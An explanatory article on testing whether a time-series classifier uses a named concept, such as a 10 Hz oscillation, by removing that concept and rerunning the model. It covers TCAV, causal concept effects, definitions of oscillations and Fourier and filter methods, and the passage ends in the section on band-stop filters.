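# Testing whether a classifier uses a named concept by removing that concept from its input

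## Concept-based explanations and the removal test

A concept-based explanation attributes a machine-learning model's output to a pattern people can name, such as stripes in a photograph, a rising trend in a temperature record or an oscillation in a recording of brain activity. Such explanations come from explainable AI, the field that tries to make the workings of opaque models understandable. They are easier to read than a list of important pixels, but they can be wrong, and readers can't tell this from the wording. The removal test is one way to check them. It involves removing the named pattern from the input, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the model again to see whether the output changes.

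### Classifiers, time series and concepts

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each of several classes; its prediction is the class with the highest score. A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Classifiers for time series are often deep neural networks. People use them to diagnose heart rhythms from electrocardiograms, spot anomalies in stock prices and predict when machines will need repair, according to Schlegel and Seidl's survey *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026).

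The field has no agreed definition of a concept, as Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *C-SHAP for time series*. They borrow a working definition from Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, where a concept is a higher-level unit than individual input values such as pixels. Examples include a car or nighttime in a picture, and the trend, overall scale or activity in a frequency band in a time series. In *ConceptCF*, Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) present a later method that explains a classifier's output in terms of such concepts. One such explanation is that a motion classifier would have predicted "Sit" instead of "Walk" if the scale of the movement had been larger.

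An invented signal makes the idea concrete. It lasts 2 seconds at 100 samples per second, which gives 200 values, and it is the sum of three sinusoids, that is, smooth waves of fixed frequency and amplitude:

x(t) = 3 sin(2π · 1t) + 1 sin(2π · 10t) + 0.4 sin(2π · 32t)

The frequencies are 1, 10 and 32 Hz (cycles per second). A sinusoid of amplitude A has a mean square of A²/2, and because each wave completes a whole number of cycles in the 2 seconds, the mean squares add to 4.5 + 0.5 + 0.08 = 5.08. The 10 Hz wave accounts for about a tenth of the total. Suppose a classifier that labels such signals "flagged" or "normal" flags this one, and someone offers the explanation "flagged because of the 10 Hz oscillation".

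A list of important time points could not express that explanation well, because the 10 Hz wave runs through the entire signal but is exactly zero at 40 of the 200 samples. Jutte and colleagues make the same point about trends. A trend appears across all the points together, so its importance cannot be assigned to any single point.

### Three claims in one sentence

A reader of "flagged because of the 10 Hz oscillation" could take it to mean any of these:

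- The pattern is in the input. This is a fact about one signal, and a plot of its frequencies settles it.
- The pattern goes with the class in the data. This is a fact about a collection of signals, for instance that most flagged ones contain a 10 Hz oscillation and most normal ones do not.
- The model uses the pattern. This is a fact about the classifier: its output would be different if the oscillation were different and the rest of the signal stayed the same.

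The explanation is that the model uses the pattern. Evidence that the pattern is in the input and goes with the class is much easier to get, but it doesn't show that the model uses the pattern. Suppose the flagged signals in the training data tend to contain both the 10 Hz and the 32 Hz wave. A network can then separate the classes using the 32 Hz wave alone. If it does, an explanation that cites the 10 Hz wave is false, even though that wave is in the input and goes with the class. Goyal and colleagues give a visual example, a set of street photographs where cars and bicycles usually occur together. A good bicycle detector may give the same score after someone edits the cars out.

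### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what drives the model's output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

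The 10 Hz explanation would be very plausible if the signal were an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Ten hertz lies in the alpha band (8 to 12 Hz), one of the five standard bands that Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) use in *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model*. A neurologist would accept the explanation because of what they know about brains, but the classifier may be using something else.

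Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it, because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. Correct labels cannot establish faithfulness either, since a faithful explanation must also cover the model's mistakes. If the classifier flagged a healthy signal because of its 10 Hz wave, an explanation that cites the wave is faithful even though the classification is wrong.

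The explanation must still be tested against the model itself. One such test is erasure, which deletes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest, with the expectation that the decision will change. Jacovi and Goldberg are wary of its assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently. They also doubt that any explanation will ever prove faithful without exception, so they call for degrees of faithfulness for a given model, task or region of inputs. The removal test erases a concept instead of words or pixels, and its result is also a matter of degree.

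### TCAV: associations inside the model

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a leading method for concept-based explanation that removes nothing from the input. One of the paper's examples is whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. The analyst feeds the network pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and records the activations, the numbers that one inner layer computes for each picture. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's dividing plane, pointing to the striped side.

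Next the analyst calculates whether each picture's zebra score would rise or fall if the activations moved a tiny step along that vector. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures whose zebra score would rise. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues found evidence that TCAV works. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, and varied how often the caption was right. The TCAV scores closely matched whether a network depended on the object or on the caption. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps instead (pictures that mark the important pixels) chose correctly between the two 52% of the time, about what guessing would give. The experimenters determined the right answer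 with a removal test, in which they took the captions away and measured how the networks' accuracy changed.

Madsen and colleagues applied TCAV to EEG in a case close to the invented signal. Their network distinguished left-fist from right-fist movements, performed or imagined, and their concepts included alpha activity in particular areas of the brain. For the left fist, alpha activity in the right hemisphere's sensory and motor cortex aligned positively with the class at all five layers they examined, while the scores for the same area on the left were negative or insignificant. These results fit the physiology, but they only show alignment between directions inside the network. The researchers did not filter the alpha activity out of a recording to see whether the network's answer changed.

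The vector may represent something other than the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) demonstrated this with 148 visual concepts and a standard image network. For each concept, they trained an ordinary linear classifier of the kind TCAV relies on and collected its false positives, pictures that it classified as containing the concept but that did not. They then trained a second classifier to recognise those false positives. Although it was trained without any examples of the concept, it detected the concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier and 50% for guessing. A good part of what an ordinary vector captures is therefore what tends to appear alongside the concept.

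Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found a related fault when they examined a skin-cancer classifier. They trained it on images in which no microscope lens (an artificial mark) was visible, then examined it with sets of images in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma, from 0.30 to 0.94. The lens's importance according to a linear probe, a classifier trained to read a concept from a layer, rose with the correlation. Two scores based on concept activation vectors stayed high and fluctuated. Only the images changed between these measurements, not the network. Rane and colleagues' own method, which weighs all the concepts jointly, kept the lens's importance below 1% in the last two layers, but they describe it as observational too and advise confirming its findings with targeted tests.

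### The causal concept effect

To say that a model uses a pattern is to make a causal claim, and Goyal and colleagues define it as one. Let f be the classifier's output, and let C be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The causal concept effect is

E[f | do(C=1)] − E[f | do(C=0)]

Here E is the average over inputs. The do-notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, where do(C=0) means that someone intervenes to set C to 0 and holds everything else fixed. The ordinary average E[f | C=0] covers only the inputs that already lack the concept, and these may differ from the others in many other ways. For example, street photographs without cars may also have fewer bicycles. Under do(C=0), the average covers all the original photographs with any cars removed.

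The definition requires changing a single concept without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues point out that this can fail, for example when two concepts are mutually exclusive. The effect also depends on the process that produces the inputs, so it is a property of a classifier on a particular kind of data.

Their simplest experiment shows why the "do" matters. Each image contained one red or green bar, and a network learned to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Because the experimenters drew the images themselves, they could recolour the bar in every test image, change nothing else, and compute the effect of colour exactly. When both colours were equally common in both classes, the causal effect and the TCAV score were both zero. Then they made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, the network still gave the same prediction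 whichever colour the bar had, so the causal effect was again zero, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

With other mixtures the network did come to depend on colour:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal concept effect | Difference of ordinary averages | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | not reported | 1.0 |
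| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A TCAV score of 1.0 went with no effect in one network and an effect of 0.58 in another. Goyal and colleagues say the false alarm was probably due to the correlation between colour and class. TCAV's scoring method may also contribute, because it counts whether the class score would rise but not by how much. A tiny positive sensitivity in every image is therefore enough for a score of 1.0. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, also co-wrote this criticism and a later review, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. The review states that TCAV captures an associative relationship, while the causal concept effect captures a causal one.

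Few researchers can recreate their data with a concept changed, so for natural images Goyal and colleagues estimate the effect with a generative model, a network that produces altered images. The invented signal is easier to alter. Setting C to 0 means subtracting the 10 Hz wave, which leaves the 1 and 32 Hz waves unchanged. The effect for this one signal is the difference between the classifier's scores with and without the 10 Hz wave. Averaging such differences over many signals estimates the causal concept effect.

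### The steps of the test

The edited signal is a counterfactual, an input altered to show what the model would output if something were different. Most of the methods that Schlegel and Seidl survey create counterfactuals by searching for a small change that switches the predicted class, as does *ConceptCF* by Jutte and colleagues. In a removal test, the explanation instead determines the change in advance, and the tester records whatever output results.

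The tester first writes a rule that a computer can apply to detect the concept and measure how much of it is present. The tester then removes the concept from the input and checks that it is gone. Because a classifier may react to any unfamiliar alteration, the tester also makes control edits, which change the input in a comparable way but leave the concept intact. The tester runs the classifier on the original, the edited version and the controls, and measures how much each edit changes the output. Finally, the tester carefully judges how well the result supports the explanation, because the output can change or stay the same for reasons other than the one under test.

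## Defining the concept so that it can be removed

Unlike the invented signal, real recordings come without a formula from which a tester can subtract a wave. The tester therefore needs to take more care with the concept's operational definition, the rule written at the start of the test. The concept counts as removed once a recording no longer meets this definition. The word "oscillation" can be defined in at least five ways, which give different results even for simple signals.

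### Power in a fixed band

Most studies of brain oscillations rely on fixed frequency bands, according to Donoghue, Haller and colleagues (2020) in *Parameterizing neural power spectra into periodic and aperiodic components*. The power in a band is what its frequencies contribute to the signal's mean square. In the invented signal, the band from 8 to 12 Hz has a power of 0.5, all of it from the 10 Hz wave. Under this definition, removing the oscillation means reducing the band's power to zero or below a stated limit.

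Signals with no rhythm also have power in the band. Donoghue and colleagues give the examples of white noise (a series of unrelated random values) and a single sharp pulse. Both contain every frequency, so a filter tuned to 8–12 Hz always lets some power through. Brain recordings have an irregular background of this kind, which the researchers call aperiodic activity. Its power falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f^χ, where χ sets how steeply it falls.

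Measuring oscillation by a band's share of the power can be misleading. If a signal has no rhythm and its power falls as 1/f between 1 and 50 Hz, the share between 8 and 12 Hz is ln(12/8) / ln(50/1), or 10.4%. The invented signal contains a 10 Hz wave, but its share is 0.5/5.08, or 9.8%. By this measure, the signal with no rhythm would have slightly more oscillation than the one with the wave.

Low power in the 8–12 Hz band is different from the absence of an oscillation. Donoghue and colleagues list four changes that can lower power in that band by the same amount: the oscillation weakens, its frequency shifts, power drops at all frequencies, or the exponent of the background changes. Only the first partly removes the oscillation. If a tester filters 8–12 Hz out of a recording with no oscillation and the classifier's output changes, the classifier was sensitive to something in that band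 other than an oscillation.

Fixed limits can also leave part of a real oscillation behind. Older adults tend to have slower alpha rhythms than younger adults, and Donoghue and colleagues found that the 8–12 Hz band missed more of the older group's alpha power. Removing that band would leave more of the alpha power in older people's data, which could make a classifier seem to depend less on alpha in that group.

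### A peak above the background

An alternative is to define an oscillation as a narrow peak that rises above the background in the power spectrum, the plot of power against frequency. *Electrophysiological Frequency Band Ratio Measures Conflate Periodic and Aperiodic Neural Activity* gives the model in logarithmic units:

log₁₀ P(f) = b − χ log₁₀ f + Σ aₙ exp(−(f − cₙ)² / 2wₙ²)

The terms b and χ describe the height and steepness of the background. Each peak has a height aₙ, a centre frequency cₙ and a width wₙ.

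Donoghue and colleagues' algorithm estimates these numbers from a recording. It fits the background and subtracts it, then finds the highest remaining point. If that point exceeds a noise threshold, the algorithm fits a bell curve there, subtracts the curve and searches again. When no point exceeds the threshold, it fits all the peaks together, subtracts them from the original spectrum and fits the background again. In one real spectrum, it found peaks at 10.0 and 16.3 Hz, and the complete model accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

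The 10.0 Hz peak had a height of 0.69, so power at that frequency was 10^0.69, or about 4.9, times the background. Removing the peak under this definition means cutting the power at 10 Hz to about a fifth of its original value, level with the background. Removing all power in the band would leave a gap in an otherwise smooth spectrum.

The choice between band power and peaks affects where theta activity (3 to 7 Hz) is detected. Donoghue and colleagues applied their algorithm to magnetoencephalography (recordings of the brain's magnetic field) from 80 people at rest. They found theta peaks only sometimes in frontal regions and almost never in visual regions. Band power would have shown theta activity everywhere.

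Checking for peaks can still suggest a separate oscillation where there is none, or miss one that is present. Donoghue and colleagues caution that sharp-edged rhythms produce extra peaks at multiples of their own frequency, and that rare bursts of oscillation in a long recording may produce no clear peak.

### Repetition

An oscillation can also be defined by the fact that it repeats. Autocorrelation measures this by comparing a signal with a copy of itself shifted by some delay. For a signal with a mean of zero, it is

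r(τ) = Σ x(t) x(t+τ) / Σ x(t)²

A pure 10 Hz wave has an autocorrelation of 1 at a delay of 0.1 seconds (one full cycle) and −1 at 0.05 seconds (half a cycle). Removing the concept means destroying the repetition, whatever the shape of the repeating pattern.

A single autocorrelation value is a poor definition of the concept. The invented signal has an autocorrelation of 0.82 at 0.1 seconds (when the end of the signal wraps round to the start). Without the 10 Hz wave the value is still 0.80, because the large 1 Hz wave changes little in a tenth of a second. The shape of the autocorrelation curve is more informative. Between half a cycle and a full cycle of the 10 Hz wave, the autocorrelation rises from 0.73 to 0.82 when the wave is present and falls from 0.92 to 0.80 when it is absent.

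The square wave shows how repetition and band power come apart. An ideal 10 Hz square wave jumps between 1 and −1, and it is a sum of sinusoids:

x(t) = (4/π) [sin(2π · 10t) + (1/3) sin(2π · 30t) + (1/5) sin(2π · 50t) + …]

The 10 Hz term is the fundamental, and the terms at higher multiples are harmonics. The fundamental contributes (4/π)²/2 = 8/π², or 81%, of the total mean square of 1. Removing it leaves about 19% of the power, including 9% at 30 Hz and 3% at 50 Hz. The remainder has no power between 8 and 12 Hz and no peak at 10 Hz, but it still repeats exactly every 0.1 seconds, so its autocorrelation at that delay is still 1. A classifier that counts sharp edges could therefore give the same output, and a tester who looked only at the 8–12 Hz band would wrongly conclude that the classifier didn't use the rhythm.

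Real rhythms can behave in the same way. *Novel cyclic homogeneous oscillation detection method for high accuracy and specific characterization* describes a theta rhythm in the human auditory cortex with harmonic peaks in the higher-frequency alpha and beta bands. A statistical test showed that the timing of the theta and beta activity was locked at one theta cycle to three beta cycles, as it would be for parts of a single non-sinusoidal wave. Removing "the beta oscillation" from such a recording would change the shape of the theta wave.

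### Brief bursts

The definitions so far describe an oscillation as sustained. Van Ede, Quinn and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Oscillations*, discuss evidence that some brain rhythms are short bursts of one or a few cycles that look continuous only when researchers average many trials. They set out four possibilities: a steady rhythm, a steady rhythm that varies in strength, bursts at irregular times, and a steady rhythm that becomes measurable only when it crosses a threshold. Noise makes these hard to tell apart because it can hide the weak stretches of a steady rhythm. Van Ede and colleagues suggest checking how far ahead the timing of the wave stays predictable, since an irregular burst doesn't help predict when the next will come.

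A rule for detecting bursts needs a threshold. *Robust estimation of 1/f activity improves oscillatory burst detection* (Seymour, Alexander and Maguire, 2022) builds on a framework that requires power to stay above the estimated background for a minimum duration. Removing the bursts then means finding those intervals and taking the wave out of them, while leaving the rest of the recording unchanged. If the rhythm was continuous but varied in strength, its weaker stretches will remain.

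A burst can be obvious when it occurs but too small to see in the spectrum of the whole recording. For example, three cycles of a 10 Hz wave with an amplitude of 1 last 0.3 seconds. In a ten-minute recording, they add 0.5 × 0.3/600 = 0.00025 to the mean square, which is 1/2000 of what a steady wave of the same amplitude adds.

Some thresholds depend on the recording. *Oscillatory Bursting as a Mechanism for Temporal Coupling and Information Coding* describes a method that sets the threshold at the 98th percentile of power. About 2% of the power values used to set it therefore lie above it, even when they come from pure noise. If the tester recomputes the percentile after removing the bursts, the rule will mark new ones and the removal will never be complete, so the tester has to keep the threshold at its value from before the edit.

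### A formula in temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for describing how a signal behaves over time. *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define concepts for STELLE, a time-series classifier. The operator F means that a condition holds at some point in an interval, and G means that it holds throughout. For example, the formula F[0,10](τ ≥ 25 ∧ G[0,60] τ ≥ 22), where τ is the temperature, describes a room that reaches 25 degrees within ten minutes and then stays at or above 22 degrees for an hour.

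A 10 Hz oscillation lasting 2 seconds could have this formula:

G[0,1.9]( F[0,0.1](x ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,0.1](x ≤ −0.5) )

A signal satisfies the formula if, within a tenth of a second after any moment, it rises to 0.5 or above and falls to −0.5 or below. The logic also defines robustness, a measure of degree that is positive when a signal satisfies the formula by some margin and negative when it violates the formula. For a pure 10 Hz wave of amplitude A, the robustness is A − 0.5.

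The formula is exact, but it doesn't match what most people mean by a 10 Hz oscillation. A 32 Hz wave of the same amplitude also satisfies it. The invented signal doesn't, because the 1 Hz wave keeps it above 1.4 between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. The formula can also become false while nearly all of the oscillation remains. Because the condition must hold throughout, raising just one of a pure wave's twenty troughs above −0.5 is enough. A tester who uses such a formula needs to require more than a change from true to false.

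The table applies all five definitions to the same signals. Weak noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and strong noise one of 5.

| Signal | Power in 8–12 Hz | Peak at 10 Hz | Repeats every 0.1 s | Burst in 8–12 Hz | Formula true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 10 Hz wave, amplitude 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | One long burst | Yes |
| The invented signal | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a ripple | One long burst | No |
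| 2 seconds of strong white noise | Yes | No | No | Rarely | Usually |
| 10 Hz square wave without its fundamental | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three cycles in ten minutes of weak noise | Slightly more than noise | No | No | Yes | No |

### Concepts that depend on one another

Some methods define a whole set of concepts at once by splitting the signal into components. C-SHAP, the method of Jutte and colleagues, estimates how much each component contributes to a model's output. Its custom decomposition is

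x = trend + bias + scale × (LF + variance × HF)

LF and HF are the low- and high-frequency components, the slow and rapid changes in the signal. The algorithm extracts the components from left to right. It fits a straight line to get the trend, takes the mean of what is left as the bias, and takes the largest absolute value of the rest as the scale. It then divides by the scale and separates the slow changes with a wavelet filter, which breaks the signal into short waves of different sizes. The variance component measures how strongly the remaining fast activity fluctuates from moment to moment, and the high-frequency component is whatever remains.

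Some of the concepts in the formula cannot be removed separately. Setting the scale to zero deletes both frequency components and leaves a straight line. Setting the variance to zero deletes the high-frequency component, and if that component is zero, the variance has nothing to act on. Any signal that fluctuates must do so by some amount, so a tester can change the scale while keeping the fluctuations but cannot remove it. C-SHAP swaps in components from 100 training examples and averages the model's outputs, so its results show the effect of changing the scale rather than removing it.

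The order of extraction also matters. The invented signal has no trend in its formula, but a straight line fitted to it falls by about 1.5 units per second, almost entirely because of where the 1 Hz wave starts and stops. Removing this "trend" would tilt that wave. The 10 Hz wave also has no component of its own. Jutte and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between slow and rapid changes is subjective, and in their method it depends on a threshold in the wavelet filter.

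Jutte and colleagues also show that the choice of decomposition can change the explanation. They used two decompositions to explain the same classifier's output for one movement recording. With the custom decomposition, scale was the most influential concept and the high-frequency component was unimportant. The other decomposition, a standard wavelet transform, has no scale component, and its most influential part was the smooth approximation of the signal. The component that held the rapid oscillation again scored low, which they attribute to the transform spreading the signal's maximum amplitude over several components. Someone who read only the wavelet explanation could easily miss that the size of the fluctuations mattered.

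Jutte and Odyurt (2026), in *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, changed the concepts to suit an industrial problem. Their network used the electrical current drawn by a small computer to detect whether the machine was running normally, had a faulty fan or was getting too little voltage. The current jumped between levels, and one existing technique, empirical mode decomposition, could not represent the jumps. A wavelet transform could, but the researchers doubted that engineers would be able to interpret its components. They settled on

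x = levels + peaks + scale × (LF + HF)

An algorithm finds jumps in the current by looking for sudden changes, and the levels are the average current in each stretch between jumps. They replace C-SHAP's single trend and bias, which would describe a stepped signal badly. The variance component is gone, so the high-frequency component no longer depends on it, but setting the scale to zero would still delete both frequency components.

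Levels, one of the new concepts, had the most influence on the network, and its errors tended to occur where the levels of different conditions overlapped. Jutte and Odyurt reasoned that longer inputs would contain more levels and be less ambiguous. When they lengthened the inputs from 100 to 400 measurements, accuracy rose from 83.8% to 92.3%. This fits their explanation, but longer inputs also give the network more information of every other kind.

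Jutte and Odyurt define peaks as outliers "below the first quantile or above the third quantile". If "quantile" means quartile, half of all the values in a signal are peaks. They published their code, and a tester would need to check it before trying to remove a peak. They also decided against setting components to zero because they considered a current with no high-frequency activity unrealistic.

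### Who or what chooses the concept

In C-SHAP and the industrial study, researchers chose the concepts and wrote rules for them. Readers can inspect written rules, but a classifier may rely on something nobody thought to list.

TCAV relies on sets of examples instead. In 2024, Brenner, Knispel and colleagues, in *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, applied it to a network that distinguishes normal from abnormal EEG recordings with 85.1% accuracy. They built their example sets in several ways:

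- For events such as epileptic spikes, they cut out passages that specialists had labelled.
- For frequency bands, they filtered real EEG so that only one band remained, or generated artificial sine waves within the band.
- For age and sex, they sorted recordings by the patients' details.

Whether a frequency band seemed to matter to the network depended partly on what Brenner and colleagues compared its examples with. When they used random EEG, theta and delta (1–3 Hz) were the only frequency bands with significant scores. When they compared the bands with one another, theta remained significant in every layer they tested, delta was no longer significant, and alpha, beta and gamma had high scores in some layers.

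Example sets are also hard to use for deciding what to remove. If an EEG recording is filtered to leave only alpha, a network may respond to the absence of the other frequencies. Labelled passages can contain other events that overlap with the intended one. For concepts such as the patient's sex, there is no obvious part of the signal to remove. Brenner and colleagues count it as an advantage that TCAV needs only labels and no precise definition of the difference between concepts, but a removal test requires that definition.

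ECLAD-ts finds concepts without human labels (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025, *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts*). It collects the activations of several layers of a network at every time step and sorts the time steps into clusters. Each cluster is a concept, and a person looks at where it occurs to work out what it represents. The method uses the network's gradients, which measure its sensitivity to tiny changes in the input, to estimate how important the concept is in each channel, or separately recorded signal.

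In one experiment, half of the artificial signals contained a distinctive local shape. ECLAD-ts gave the highest importance to stretches of uninterrupted background rather than to the shape, and Holzapfel and colleagues concluded that the network relied mainly on whether anything interrupted the background. To remove that concept, the tester would have to add an interruption, because deleting the shape would create more uninterrupted background.

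ECLAD-ts is less suited to oscillations that run through a whole signal, because it assigns each time step to exactly one cluster. It therefore cannot mark the 1, 10 and 32 Hz waves of the invented signal as three concepts present at the same time. The outcome also still depends on human judgment, since Holzapfel and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 concepts per network and chose the number to report by visual inspection.

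In STELLE, a program generates formulae at random from a grammar and keeps those that behave differently from one another on a set of signals, preferring short ones. Every formula has an exact meaning but may not match a pattern people have a name for. After choosing formulae for an explanation, STELLE tunes their thresholds to separate the classes better and negates any that do not hold for the signal being explained, so a removal test would have to use the adjusted versions. STELLE also stretches the time intervals in its formulae to fit longer recordings, so a formula for a cycle of 0.1 seconds would describe a cycle of 0.2 seconds in a recording twice as long.

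### Familiar names with unfamiliar meanings

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that naming a concept can go wrong even when the name comes from human labels. The labels usually come from existing collections, and the people who made them may have meant something different by the name than the reader of the explanation does. A doctor may also need a term such as "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. Marconato and colleagues therefore treat interpretability as successful communication between a machine and a particular person.

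They make the idea precise by imagining that the person has a set of knobs, each controlling one concept as the person understands it, and can watch the machine's concepts while turning them. The person can safely transfer a name to a machine concept if it stays the same when any other knob turns and moves consistently in one direction when the matching knob turns. The second condition is needed because a machine concept could respond to a single knob in such a scrambled way that nobody could read its value.

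The same check works for operational definitions. Suppose one knob controls the amplitude of a 10 Hz wave and another controls the strength of the background noise. Power in the 8–12 Hz band rises with the amplitude, as it should, but it also rises with the noise, so calling it "alpha oscillation" can mislead. The height of a peak above the background is a better measure, because it is designed to stay the same when the peak and the whole background move up or down together.

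Marconato and colleagues also discuss leakage, in which a concept carries information about something its name doesn't cover. In one example, a network learns to predict the shape and size of an object in a picture, and its predictions also reveal the object's position. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment that found a similar mismatch. Researchers covered the part of an image that contained a concept, and models trained to predict concepts still predicted that some of the covered ones were present. A model's prediction that a concept is present or absent is therefore weak evidence about whether an edit removed it.

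Text annotation offers an analogy for how much a definition can matter. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) compares the labels three language models gave the same texts under competing definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. The labels from two definitions disagreed on an average of 2.9% to 61.0% of the texts, depending on the concept and the model. In a control that reworded a definition without changing its rules, the labels disagreed on 1.4% to 22.2%. Changing the definition always had a larger effect than rewording it.

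The 61.0% should be treated with caution because it comes from one model's labels for fake news. The texts were single sentences that often lacked the facts needed to apply the definitions, and the model gave nearly all of them the same label under most of the prompts. None of these percentages apply to oscillations, but a tester can use the same design by applying two defensible definitions to the same recordings and counting how often the results differ. A trivial change, such as moving the upper limit of the alpha band from 12 to 13 Hz, can serve as the control.

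### What to write down before the test

There are so many possible definitions that a tester who picks one after seeing the classifier's outputs can often find one that supports the explanation. The tester should therefore decide the following and write it down before running the classifier.

The definition should specify the quantity to measure and how to treat the background and any harmonics. If the concept is a rhythm of any shape, the harmonics are part of it and must be removed too, but they should be kept if the concept is strictly the sinusoid at 10 Hz.

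One threshold determines when the concept is present in the original, and a lower one determines when an edit has removed it. Both should stay fixed after the edit, as the percentile rule for bursts illustrates.

The tester should record whether the concept covers the whole recording or only the bursts within it. According to *Activation-Inhibition dynamics of the oscillatory bursts of the human EEG*, the boundaries of a burst depend on the chosen amplitude or number of cycles, so the tester should record those values too.

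Brenner and colleagues' network received 20 channels at once. If a tester removes alpha from one channel, the same rhythm may still reach the network through neighbouring channels. Testing an explanation based on alpha activity over the right motor cortex requires a different edit from testing one based on alpha activity in general.

The entry for the invented signal could define the concept as the sinusoid at exactly 10 Hz, measured by its amplitude over the full 2 seconds of the only channel. The concept is present at an amplitude of 0.5 or more and removed at 0.05 or less. The 1 and 32 Hz waves are not part of it.

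## Removing an oscillation by filtering or decomposition

A tester can remove an oscillation from a recording by splitting the recording into parts, dropping the part that contains the oscillation and adding up the rest. Fourier transforms, band-stop filters, wavelets and empirical mode decomposition all do this, but they set the boundaries between the parts in different places. ConceptCF and IMFACT, two methods from 2026, use the same kinds of decomposition to search for a change that flips a classifier's prediction. A tester would have to adapt either method to test a claim about a particular oscillation.

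### The Fourier transform, step by step

The discrete Fourier transform writes a signal of n values as a sum of n waves of evenly spaced frequencies. For the 200 values of the invented signal, numbered x₀ to x₁₉₉, the coefficients are

Xₖ = Σⱼ xⱼ e^(−2πi·jk/200)

and the inverse transform recovers the signal:

xⱼ = (1/200) Σₖ Xₖ e^(2πi·jk/200)

The index k numbers the frequency bins. Because the recording lasts 2 seconds, the bins are 0.5 Hz apart, and bin 20 corresponds to 10 Hz. A real-valued wave also needs a mirror bin, 200 − k, because a sine is the sum of two complex exponentials that turn in opposite directions. Only six of the invented signal's 200 coefficients differ from zero:

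| Wave | Bins | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz, amplitude 3 | 2 and 198 | −300i and 300i |
| 10 Hz, amplitude 1 | 20 and 180 | −100i and 100i |
| 32 Hz, amplitude 0.4 | 64 and 136 | −40i and 40i |

The tester sets X₂₀ and X₁₈₀ to zero and applies the inverse transform. The result is 3 sin(2π · 1t) + 0.4 sin(2π · 32t), exactly the original signal without its 10 Hz wave.

Removing the oscillation requires zeroing both bin 20 and bin 180. If the tester zeroes only bin 20, bin 180 still contributes ½ sin(2π · 10t) + (i/2) cos(2π · 10t), so the signal is no longer real-valued. A program that discards the imaginary part without warning will return a signal with a 10 Hz wave of amplitude 0.5, which still counts as present under the definition written down for this signal.

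The removal is this clean only because the wave completes a whole number of cycles. A 10.25 Hz wave completes 20.5 cycles in 2 seconds, so its power spreads over all the bins. Zeroing the two nearest bins and their mirrors leaves about 19% of that power, and zeroing everything from 8 to 12 Hz leaves about 4%. An alternative, described in *Connectivity Analysis in EEG Data*, is to fit a sine and a cosine of the right frequency to the recording and subtract them. At 10 Hz this gives the same result as zeroing the two bins, and it also works at 10.25 Hz if the tester knows the frequency. It works less well when a rhythm's strength or timing drifts, and Klug and Kloosterman (2022) warn in *Zapline‐plus*, a paper on removing electrical interference from brain recordings, that such fits can leave some of a fluctuating wave behind.

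In a real recording, zeroing the bins also removes the background activity. Spectral interpolation instead gives the bins the strength of their neighbours, which suits a definition of an oscillation as a peak above the background. *Interference suppression techniques for OPM-based MEG*, for example, replaces a 1 Hz band around each interference frequency, using the frequencies within 1 Hz on either side. If the bins keep their original phases, however, a faint copy of the wave remains, in phase with the original. *The significance of neural inter-frequency power correlations* uses a method that randomises the phases as well. Even then, the filled-in background is a guess, because interpolation destroys whatever the recording contained at those frequencies.

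### Band-stop filters

A band-stop filter computes each output value as a weighted sum of nearby input values, with weights chosen so that waves in the chosen band cancel. Some designs also include earlier outputs in the sum. A zero-phase filter avoids shifting the remaining waves in time, usually by running over the signal once forwards and once backwards.

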